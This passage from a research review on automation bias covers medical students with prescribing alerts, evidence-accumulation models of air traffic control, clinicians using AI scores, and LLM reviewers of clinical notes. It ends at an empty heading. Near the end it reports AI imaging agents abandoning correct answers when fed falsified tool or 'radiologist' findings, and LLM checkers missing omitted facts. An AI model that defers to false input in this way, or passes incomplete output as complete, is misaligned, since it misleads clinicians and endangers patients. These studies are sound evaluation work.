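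Half of the estimates in each session had a ten-second limit. With the AI, experts crossed the threshold in the wrong direction 19 times under the limit and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points under the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that time pressure increased the AI's influence. The weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. But experts working alone had a larger average error under time pressure, 15.3 percentage points instead of 13.6. They may therefore have reasonably given the AI more weight because they knew their own estimates were hurried.

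## Medical students prescribing with electronic alerts

A doctor who doubts an alert about a medicine can look the medicine up, which usually gives a clearer answer than looking again at a faint shadow on a mammogram. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) used this to study omission and commission errors in the same people in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In their study, 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system.

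Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was a mistake severe enough that the patient should not receive it. A pharmacist rated the mistake as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. Students had to prescribe everything except the medicines they thought were mistakes, and the system let them look up any medicine in a standard reference book.

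Every student worked under three conditions, with three scenarios in each. With correct support, the software showed an alert when the student entered the dangerous medicine. With incorrect support, the software showed no alert for the dangerous medicine and showed a false alert for a safe one. In the third condition, the software was off, and students knew it.

An omission error here means prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error means leaving out the safe one because of the false alert. A general preference for acting does not explain these commission errors well, since following a false alert means not prescribing a medicine. But following the alert was probably easier, because a student who wanted to keep the medicine had to enter a reason.

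### What the alerts changed

The table gives the share of students who made each error.

| Scenario | Dangerous medicine prescribed: no alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts | Safe medicine left out: no alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Low complexity, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
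| High complexity | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts cut omission errors by 38 to 47 percentage points, and incorrect support raised them by 25 to 33 points. Lyell and colleagues write these differences as plain percentages, so they look like relative changes. The rise from 45.8% to 79.2%, for example, is 33 points but a relative increase of 73%. The abstract's figures for commission errors, 52% to 66%, are also easy to misread. They are increases over the rate without alerts, while the share of students who left out the safe medicine was 60% to 69%.

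Few students left out the safe medicine without an alert, so nearly all the commission errors came from the false alerts.

With incorrect support, omission errors were more common overall than commission errors (78% against 64%), but students missed 49% of the dangerous medicines even without alerts. Incorrect support therefore added 29 points to omission errors and 57 points to commission errors. Omission errors had less room to rise, however, so a better measure is the share of correct decisions lost. Students caught 51% of the dangerous medicines without alerts and 22% with incorrect support, a relative drop of 56%. They prescribed 93% of the safe medicines without alerts and 36% after a false alert, a relative drop of 61%. By this measure, missing alerts and false alerts did about equal harm.

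Students could make both errors in one scenario, so we can also check whether those who made one error were more likely to make the other. Lyell and colleagues don't report this, but we can work it out from their p-values. In the low-complexity scenario, 71 of the 120 students made both errors, 24 made only the omission error, 12 only the commission error, and 13 neither. If the errors were unrelated, about 66 would have made both. The correlation between the errors is 0.24 in the low-complexity scenario and only 0.09 in the high-complexity one.

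Even this weak link may come from the study's design. A student who removed the safe medicine may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking, much as misplaced frames led baggage screeners to miss knives. Every scenario contained exactly one mistake, so a student who spotted the pattern had good reason to stop. Some of the omission errors may therefore have been caused by the false alert rather than the missing one. Separating the two causes would require some scenarios with a missing alert and no false alert.

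### More medicines and interruptions

If stretched attention causes both kinds of error, both should increase when students have more to do. Lyell and colleagues tested this by varying the complexity of the scenarios and by interrupting students in some of them. Low-complexity scenarios listed three medicines and three other facts, such as allergies and test results, while high-complexity scenarios listed eight medicines and nine other facts. In the interrupted scenarios, a dose calculation appeared while the student was reading drug information, and the student had to finish it before going on.

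Neither omission nor commission errors increased noticeably when scenarios were more complex or students were interrupted. With incorrect support, students made 4 points fewer omission errors and 5 points fewer commission errors in the high-complexity scenarios than in the low-complexity ones. With interruptions, omission errors were unchanged and commission errors were 10 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. For complexity, the p-values imply that an increase of more than about 5 points in either error is unlikely, so the experiment had enough data to detect a large effect.

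This counts against the idea that overloaded students make more errors, provided the manipulations overloaded them. Students found the high-complexity scenarios more demanding. But without alerts, they missed about as many dangerous medicines on the long lists as on the short ones, so the extra material may not have made them harder to find.

Students also had no time limit and no second task. They could deal with eight medicines one after another, whereas a student in the flight task had to stop tracking to read a gauge. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a low-complexity scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a high-complexity one, or 55 and 41 seconds per medicine. Students therefore hurried somewhat on the longer lists, but mostly they spent more time on them.

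The interruptions were also a weak test because they came only while students were reading drug information, so they could not affect students who never opened any. In the scenarios without alerts, 36 of the 120 students never triggered the interruption, and the analysis left them out.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera looked at mental effort more directly in a second analysis, published in 2018. Students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who did not. If overload caused omission errors, their load should have been higher. The result suggests that students who missed the mistake had put less thought into the task, though they had attention to spare. But the causation could also run the other way, since a student who hasn't noticed a problem has less to think about.

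Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and students who did not. This apparent dissociation could arise whatever the cause of the errors. A false alert interrupts every student who receives it, and they have to deal with it whether they accept or override it, which could even out their effort.

### Who opened the drug reference

The system logged every reference entry that students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) compared this log with the students' errors, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. The table combines low- and high-complexity scenarios, so each student contributes two cases to a row.

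| Situation | Opened the relevant entry | Erred after opening it | Erred without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, no alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous medicine, silent failure | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The last row leaves out 13 cases in which the student never entered the safe medicine and so never saw the alert. The 2017 paper counted these as commission errors, but removing them changes the rate only from 67% to 65%.)

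Both omission and commission errors were associated with low verification, as wrong diagnoses were in the Berlin click logs. The identical rates in the last two rows are a coincidence. Students were three times as likely to open the entry for a falsely flagged medicine as for a dangerous one that the software had missed, as expected if a wrong prompt shows people where to look.

Students heeded about 92% of correct alerts when they had opened the entry and 91% when they had not. For false alerts, the figures were 46% and 83%. Students therefore distinguished true from false alerts better when they had opened the entry. However, they chose what to open, so those who checked may have differed from the rest. General suspicion of the software does not seem to explain the result, because suspicious students should also have rejected more of the correct alerts. But students who knew more about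 medicines may also have been more willing to check.

A lack of checking doesn't explain all the omission errors. Without alerts, students caught 127 of 240 dangerous medicines, 73 after opening the reference entry and 54 without opening it. With incorrect support they caught only 55, 20 after opening the entry and 35 without. Most of the drop was in medicines caught after opening the entry, but the number caught without opening it also fell, even though many more students were now working without the reference. Some students who could have recognised the mistake from the history and their own knowledge evidently didn't. Either they stopped thinking about medicines that raised no alert, or they had a doubt and were reassured by the lack of an alert. We can't distinguish these explanations using a log of opened pages.

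### Checking and still getting it wrong

Nearly half the students who opened the relevant entry made the error anyway. Lyell and colleagues attribute this to students looking at the information without processing it, as in the Berlin experiments.

The condition without alerts makes this less convincing for omission errors. With no alerts to rely on, 35% of students who opened the right entry still prescribed the dangerous medicine. The rate after a silent failure was 46%, but that figure is based on only 37 cases, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of these students probably missed the problem for reasons unrelated to automation.

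Commission errors are different, because the false alert still strongly influenced many students who had opened the entry that contradicted it. If every student had opened the entry and done as well as those who did, 46% would still have followed the alert and left out the safe medicine, whereas students without alerts left it out in only 8% of cases. The comparable figure was about 6% among students who checked everything in the Berlin recall experiment.

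Reading times give some support to the idea that careless reading caused the errors. Among students who opened at least one entry, those who followed a false alert spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for those who did not. Students who made omission errors spent 25%, compared with 28% for those who did not. These differences are small and only just significant. The reading times also include every entry a student opened, not just the relevant one, and a student who finds a contradiction has a reason to keep reading, so longer reading may be a result of finding it.

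Alternatively, students may have read the entry properly but not known enough to use it. Most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. To catch a dangerous medicine, a student has to connect a warning in the reference with a fact in the patient's history. Dismissing a false alert requires concluding that there is no problem because the reference doesn't mention one. One student did this, overriding an alert and writing that the drug information listed no interaction. A less confident student could read the same page, suspect that they had overlooked something, and follow the alert without being inattentive or having any special respect for computers.

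Researchers could check whether students had taken in the entry by asking them what it said, as the Berlin group did with its readings. They could also give other students the same entry and history without an alert and ask whether the medicine was safe, to see how many could have worked it out.

### From students to practising clinicians

The students had no real patients to harm. They were also told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. In fact, three of the six alerts each student was due to receive were false. A student who believed the alerts were highly accurate had less reason to check than the true error rate warranted, so the experiment can't show that students checked less than was reasonable given what they knew.

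Practising doctors receive many alerts and often override them, so they may follow fewer false alerts than these students did, but this tells us little about how they respond when no alert appears. In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, general practitioners chose medicines for written cases and could then revise their answers after seeing computer advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) reports that they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 5.2% of all cases. That figure is not comparable with the 65% of false alerts that students followed, because it is a share of all cases and counts only errors by doctors who had first answered correctly. In Goddard's study, harder cases made unaided decisions less accurate but, as with the students, did not produce more commission errors.

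Pharmacists checking pills need less medical knowledge to spot a wrong prompt, because they only have to compare two pictures. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, had 50 licensed pharmacists do this with an AI system that was right 79% of the time. The AI either showed its assessment from the start or stepped in only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. When it wrongly rejected a correct pill, trust fell about two points more on a 100-point scale if it had stepped in than if it had shown its assessment from the start. Timing made no significant difference when the AI failed to spot a wrong pill, but this happened in only five of every 100 trials, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The results are also trust ratings, which in the Berlin experiments were a poor guide to how much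 people checked.

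## A model of aided decisions in air traffic control

Trust ratings and logs of opened pages don't show how a person weighed an aid's advice against the evidence. Response times can help, because someone who leans towards the aid from the start should agree with it quickly, while someone undecided between the aid and the display should take longer. Evidence-accumulation models, a family of mathematical models in psychology, use both people's choices and their response times.

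Heathcote and Matzke (2022) compare such a model to a horse race. Each possible answer is a horse, its position is the evidence for that answer so far, and the first to reach its finishing line, or threshold, becomes the response. In the version that matters here, the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer starts with a small random amount of evidence and then gains more at a steady rate, which varies randomly from one decision to the next. If an answer starts with evidence k, gains it at rate q and has a threshold of b, the response time is

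t = t₀ + (b − k)/q

where t₀ is the time needed to take in the display and press a key. People make errors when the wrong answer happens to start high or gain evidence unusually fast.

Fitting the model to choices and response times together distinguishes people whose averages look the same. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* that a slow but accurate person may be cautious, with a high threshold, or may process the evidence well but be slow to press the key. These two possibilities produce different spreads of response times.

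### What each explanation predicts about speed

Anchoring resembles giving the aid's answer a head start, which is equivalent to lowering its threshold. Reduced attention to the display resembles slower accumulation of evidence, or a smaller difference between the rates for the right and wrong answers. The advice may also act as evidence, either by speeding up accumulation for the answer it supports (excitation) or by slowing it for the opposite answer (inhibition). Excitation and inhibition both resemble discounting, where the person uses the display but lets the advice count against it.

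In an invented example, both answers have a threshold of 2 units of evidence. Without an aid, the right answer gains 1 unit per second and the wrong answer gains 0.6. The table shows when each would reach its threshold if t₀ and random variation are ignored.

| Effect of the aid | Aid right: right answer | Aid right: wrong answer | Aid wrong: right answer | Aid wrong: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
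| None | 2.0 s | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Head start of 0.5 for the aid's answer | 1.5 s | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Excitation of 0.3 | 1.5 s | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Inhibition of 0.3 | 2.0 s | 6.7 s | 2.9 s | 3.3 s |
| Less attention (right answer slows to 0.7) | 2.9 s | 3.3 s | 2.9 s | 3.3 s |

The model always reaches the right answer here, but with random variation, a narrower lead would mean more errors. A head start and excitation both make people quicker to agree with good advice. Inhibition doesn't make them quicker to agree, but it makes them slower to reject bad advice. Less attention makes people slower and less accurate whether the aid is right or wrong, so it can't explain why good advice helps unless the advice also contributes to the decision.

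The explanations correspond only loosely to the model's parameters. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, participants looked for targets under conditions that made them more or less willing to report one. A model in which this willingness changed the rate of evidence accumulation fitted better than one in which it changed the starting point. A change in rate therefore doesn't prove that people took in the display differently.

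### Advice on every trial

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (*Psychological Science*, 2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied the model to simulated air traffic control. The 24 participants, mostly young adults and not controllers, each made 2,400 decisions over two days, 1,200 of them with an aid.

On each trial, two aircraft at the same altitude flew towards a crossing point. Participants had eight seconds to press one key if the aircraft were in conflict, meaning that they would later pass too close to each other, or another key if they were not. Half the pairs were in conflict and would pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other, while the rest would stay at least 8.5 nautical miles apart.

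In the aided blocks, the aid displayed either "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside the aircraft on every trial. It was wrong on one trial in ten, equally often for each kind of pair. In the unaided blocks, a meaningless row of symbols replaced the advice.

This design removes two confounds that affect most comparisons of omission and commission errors. A participant who accepts a wrong "NON-CONF" misses a real event, as in an omission error, and one who accepts a wrong "CONFLICT" raises a needless alarm, as in a commission error. In both cases, the participant receives an explicit message at the same point in the task and has to press a key, so a difference between the errors cannot be explained by the aid's silence or by a preference for acting. Both errors can also be compared with an unaided baseline.

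| | With the aid | Unaided, matched trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was right | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was wrong | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it 27% of the time. They would have made the same mistake on about 11% of those trials without the aid, so it accounts for roughly 16 percentage points. Participants who gained more accuracy from good advice also lost more from bad advice (r = 0.79), so the benefit and the harm probably came from the same habit.

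Overall accuracy rose to about 92%, higher than the participants or the aid achieved alone. Whether participants relied on the aid too much depends on whether success is measured by accuracy or by bonus earnings. The bonus scheme penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice, so someone who always followed the aid would have earned nothing. At the average accuracies, participants would have earned about $3.11 per aided block, compared with $3.46 if they had ignored the advice and answered as they did without the aid. They knew that accepting wrong advice would cost more, but not how much more.

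### Suppressing the other answer

The response times match the inhibition row of the invented example. Good advice made participants more accurate but no faster, and bad advice slowed those who correctly rejected it. The fitted model also supports inhibition, because advice mainly reduced the rate at which evidence built up for the opposite answer and only slightly increased the rate for the answer it supported.

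Thresholds barely changed. Strickland and colleagues also tried a model in which the threshold could shift with the aid's recommendation, which would have captured a head start for the recommended answer, but they found no support for it. This counts against anchoring, at least when the advice and the evidence appear together, though the result may differ when they appear separately. Boag and colleagues describe a medical-image task in which participants received a cue that was right 65% of the time, and the cue shifted their bias towards the answer it indicated.

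Strickland and colleagues call the suppression "inhibitory control" because they think it lets people use advice without handing over the decision. Excitation could in principle push an answer over its threshold without any evidence from the display, but inhibition only holds back the alternative, so the person still needs that evidence to respond.

However, this safeguard can fail, because some evidence for the wrong answer builds up from the display on every trial. If the advice inhibits the right answer enough, the wrong one reaches its threshold first. In simulations from the fitted model, inhibition produced most of the harm from wrong advice and most of the benefit from right advice.

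The word "control" also suggests a deliberate strategy, which the model's fit can't establish. Strickland and colleagues point to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. A mismatched word, such as "red" in green ink, slows them a lot, while a matching word speeds them up only a little. People show this asymmetry even though they are trying to ignore the word, and an aid's advice may produce a similar asymmetry even when people try to ignore it.

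Part of the apparent inhibition may come from the time taken to read the advice. The model allowed only one t₀ for each participant, so any extra reading time in the aided blocks had to be captured by other parameters, probably as slower accumulation. This extra time could also have hidden a speed-up from excitation. Reading is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because correct rejections of wrong advice took almost half a second longer than the matched unaided decisions, which is a long time to read one familiar word. Including some trials without advice in the aided blocks would show how much of the slowing came from working with an aid at all.

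Participants may also have looked at the aircraft less carefully when they had the aid. On the z scale used earlier for sensitivity, right advice raised accuracy by 0.33 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.61. If every participant had leaned towards the aid by the same amount, the gain and the loss would have been equal. The larger loss could mean that participants discriminated less well with the aid, but it could also come from differences between people. If half of them had ignored the aid and half had leaned towards it by one unit, average accuracy would have been 94% with right advice and 74% with wrong advice, even if everyone had looked just as carefully as without the aid.

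### One mechanism for both errors

The model let the rates differ between conflicts and non-conflicts, so it could have revealed different processes behind the two errors. For each effect, the table shows the estimated change divided by its uncertainty, which measures how clearly the effect differed from zero.

| Aircraft | Advice | Inhibition | Excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | "CONFLICT" (right) | 11.41 | 2.13 |
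| In conflict | "NON-CONF" (wrong) | 10.24 | 2.65 |
| Not in conflict | "NON-CONF" (right) | 13.21 | 2.13 |
| Not in conflict | "CONFLICT" (wrong) | 9.80 | 2.65 |

Inhibition dominated in all four cases, so the same mechanism fitted missed conflicts and false detections. (The excitation values are identical for the two kinds of aircraft pair, which looks like a copying mistake, but the inhibition values don't have this problem.)

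People seem to go wrong in the same way when both mistakes come from an explicit message. This supports the idea that the two errors differ in other experiments largely because silence and prompts put different demands on people. It doesn't show that real omission errors arise through inhibition, because a wrong "NON-CONF" is a wrong prompt by the definition used here, and a controller whose aid stays silent may never look at the two aircraft.

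The task also made failures to check unlikely. Participants had only the aircraft on the screen to judge, had no second task, and could see the evidence without opening anything, so v and s were both close to 1 in the formulas for the two errors. The study is therefore about what people do once the evidence is in front of them. At that stage, the Berlin students rarely sided with the aid knowingly, but they had readings that plainly refuted the diagnosis. The participants in this study had to judge by eye, within seconds, where two moving aircraft would end up.

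### When an aid triggers the response

Inhibition may be a response to a mediocre aid. The first aid was about as accurate as the participants, and Strickland and colleagues suspected that people would use a more accurate one differently. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task in *Automated decision aids*.

Participants trusted the 95% aid more, and its advice had larger effects on their choices and response times. They used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, without counting its recommendation directly as evidence for an answer. They did count the 95% aid's recommendation as evidence, so it could help trigger a response. Participants who counted the advice more in this way also reported more trust in the aid. The earlier study found no significant link between trust and the effects of advice on performance.

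A more accurate aid deserves more weight, so its larger influence is not in itself a sign of over-reliance, even though direct accumulation sounds like the beginning of automation bias. Advice from an aid that is right 75% of the time favours its answer by 3 to 1, while advice from one that is right 95% of the time favours its answer by 19 to 1. Evidence from independent sources adds up on a logarithmic scale, where the better aid's advice is worth about 2.7 times as much.

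Direct accumulation also does not mean that people stopped looking at the aircraft. In the follow-up, correct answers were slower when the advice was wrong, so participants who resisted bad advice were still affected by what they saw on the display. But the change in mechanism makes the first study's conclusion less reassuring, because inhibition seems to become a weaker safeguard as aids improve.

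### Practised decisions and a first failure

The participants in the first study were well prepared for the aid's failures. They knew the aid was imperfect, they learned the right answer after every mistake, and after each aided block they saw how often they had wrongly agreed or disagreed with it. By the end, each had received 120 wrong recommendations. Inhibition was weaker in the second session, so their use of the aid was still changing with practice.

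The model is hard to apply to a pilot who meets one false fire warning after years of true ones, because it needs many decisions from each person and a first failure happens only once. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* also stresses that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions. One assumption is that evidence builds up in a single continuous process, but reading a warning, checking five indicators and discussing them with a colleague are separate steps. Boag and colleagues report that the standard models can still fit some decisions lasting several seconds, but a good fit doesn't show which step went wrong.

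### Later models of advice from AI

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used the same kind of model to ask whether people treat advice from AI differently from human advice. In each of two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays for broken bones and agreed or disagreed with advice that was right about 60% to 67% of the time. The advice supposedly came from AI or from people, described as other participants in the first experiment and as trained radiologists in the second.

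Participants took slightly longer to decide when the advice came from AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, this delay reflected higher thresholds, meaning that participants needed more evidence before deciding. The source of the advice made no clear difference to how fast evidence built up. If people deferred to machines as authorities, they should have needed less evidence to agree with AI. But the effect was small, and people are unlikely to see an aid as an authority when it is wrong a third of the time.

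van Maanen and colleagues also report a head start for agreeing with advice from either source, which would support anchoring. Their estimates fit this interpretation poorly. A head start has to exist before the person knows whether the advice is right, so it should be the same for right and wrong advice. In the second experiment, the threshold for agreeing with AI was lower than the threshold for disagreeing when the advice was wrong (3.03 against 4.43), but higher when it was right (4.37 against 3.01). In both cases the lower threshold belonged to the wrong answer. The model may have been using the thresholds to account for quick mistakes, not measuring a preference for agreement.

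*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes a similar head start for current AI systems, in which fluent answers move people close to acceptance before they have weighed any evidence. It also proposes that deliberately showing users a contradiction would move them back to neutral. Neither idea has been tested yet. A good test would let advice change the starting point and the accumulation rates separately, and would include decisions without advice as a baseline.

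## Current AI systems as advisers and as users of advice

Most of the aids described so far give a short output, such as an alarm, a mark or a diagnosis. A language model answers in paragraphs, and one answer can contain a false statement and also leave out something vital, so it can lead a person into both commission and omission errors.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor asks a language model how to treat a chest infection in a patient who has severe kidney disease and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The reply recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin at the full dose, which is too high for this patient's kidneys. It doesn't mention that clarithromycin strengthens warfarin's effect. A doctor who prescribes the full dose makes a commission error, because the patient's record contradicts the advice. Failing to arrange extra blood tests as well would be an omission error.

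The missing warning is a silent failure inside a prompt. Unlike a pilot whose automation fails silently, the doctor is already thinking about the right patient and drug, so they know when to check but not what for. That should raise s, the chance of looking at the right data in time, in the formula for omission errors. But a full and confident reply may also reassure the doctor, as an "all systems normal" message would. A doctor who half remembers the interaction may assume the model would have mentioned it, which lowers a, the chance of acting on what the doctor has noticed. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

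### What replies leave out, and who notices

Omissions are common in AI-written medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *IatroBench* (2026) cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real specialist consultations, where the figure was 76.6%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a check of 12,999 sentences in which Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invented-content rate of 1.47%.

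These figures depend on someone deciding what the text should have contained. An alarm can be checked against a list of events, but every written answer leaves something out. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of various details, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, agreement between graders rose to 0.66. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial products that draft notes from consultations, used a panel to verify each suspected error. The panel confirmed 6.1% of suspected omissions and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, and omissions made up a much smaller share of errors than in the earlier audits.

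Physicians seem to miss factual errors and harmful omissions in AI-drafted replies about equally often. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors of these kinds. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Nine in ten called the drafts trustworthy. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error.

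The rates may be similar because a false sentence in a draft looks like the others and, unlike a false alarm, doesn't show people where to check. But with only four flawed drafts, the comparison depends heavily on how hard each one was. It also doesn't show how many of the omissions the physicians would have made when writing their own replies.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared drafts that clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts had fewer errors overall (0.27 per draft against 0.69), but a few kinds of omission were more common in them. The largest of these differences, in drafts that failed to send the patient for more urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points. Clinicians had used only 132 drafts, so this amounts to one or two messages. This is weak evidence that clinicians reject drafts with visible mistakes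 and let incomplete ones through, though that explanation is plausible.

### Clinicians whose AI withholds its advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that scored both needless and missed treatments. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. An AI system gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

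Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the system showed all its scores, including the wrong ones. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians had first ticked a box confirming that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the system was wrong or withheld its score.

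| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to give a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought needless treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. The two errors therefore dissociate, but they don't correspond exactly to commission and omission errors. A clinician who withholds treatment because of a wrong low score has followed a wrong prompt, as with the wrong "NON-CONF" in the air traffic task. A withheld score is closer to a silent failure, except that the clinician can see that the score is missing. The 41% and the 42% may therefore have different causes.

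Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, as some mammogram readers seem to do with a missing mark. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A general reluctance to treat fits the results less well. Under the bell-curve model used for alarms, such reluctance would have cut needless treatments from 40% to about 29%, but the observed rate was 41%. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments.

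When the system showed no scores, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. People may learn from experience what it means when an AI system gives no output. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

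### Trials that score only wrong advice

Much recent work tests only how people respond to wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

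The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the tendency to follow wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50%, while the cadets got 77%. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so they don't readily explain the gap between the two groups, even though someone who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer. Participants changed their answers about as often for the human analyst as for the AI, which is evidence against people giving machines special authority in this task.

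Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess omission errors. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and when none came they moved on to the next aircraft. Measuring omission errors would require an adviser that normally flags enemy aircraft but sometimes fails to, and participants would need to be free to act whether or not it flagged one.

The same gap affects a study of 46 physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a language model's help, their accuracy on clinical questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the wrong advice came with a citation and 92% when it didn't. A citation could make the advice seem more authoritative, or it could make checking seem unnecessary. Citations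 may also have accompanied the more plausible mistakes, in which case the citation itself mattered less than it appears.

The evidence on programmers bears more on omission errors than on commission errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. An aid can thus steer people's search without making it more useful, even when nobody accepts a false claim.

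### Language models that check another model's notes

AI systems now also use the output of other software, as pilots and radiologists do. The usual automatic check on an AI-written clinical note is a second language model, which receives the note together with the transcript of the consultation. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on notes with one planted error. The checkers scored both the flawed note and a correct version. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

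One version of the checker was best at telling a note with an omission from its complete twin. When it saw each note without the twin, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so it missed more than nine in ten omissions. Trust in the note is an unlikely explanation, since the checker's only task was to find fault with it. Fox and colleagues argue that a question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

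The model did better when the prompt made it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. In effect, this prompt replaces an open search with a series of prompted checks. The model also had more room to reason in this version, which may account for some of the gain.

### Imaging agents that give up a correct answer

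*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested the opposite failure. The agents were four of Anthropic's Claude models, set up to call software tools. Each agent answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding and answered again. The finding came either as output from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often the agent abandoned a correct answer.

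| Model | Correct first answers | Gave up, tool | Gave up, "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The conditions in the last two columns differed in more than the named source, so the gap between them may not reflect deference to human authority. The radiologist's sentence was part of the user's message, and models may treat any statement from a user differently from tool output. The agents could also choose not to call the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in only eight of its 15 cases and gave up its answer in three of those (37.5%).

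Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it was mostly ignoring the tool, and its low rate with the tool doesn't show good judgement either. Haiku 4.5 had the best accuracy without the tool (90%) but gave up its correct answers most often, so skill at reading the images didn't protect the agents from this error.

The tool never failed to report a finding in this audit, so there is no omission rate. The closest substitute is how often the models gave up correct answers when the tool explicitly denied a real abnormality. The four models did so in 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7% of these cases, close to their overall rates. There is no sign that false denials and false findings affect the models differently, though there were few cases of false denial.

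### False assurances and false alarms about code

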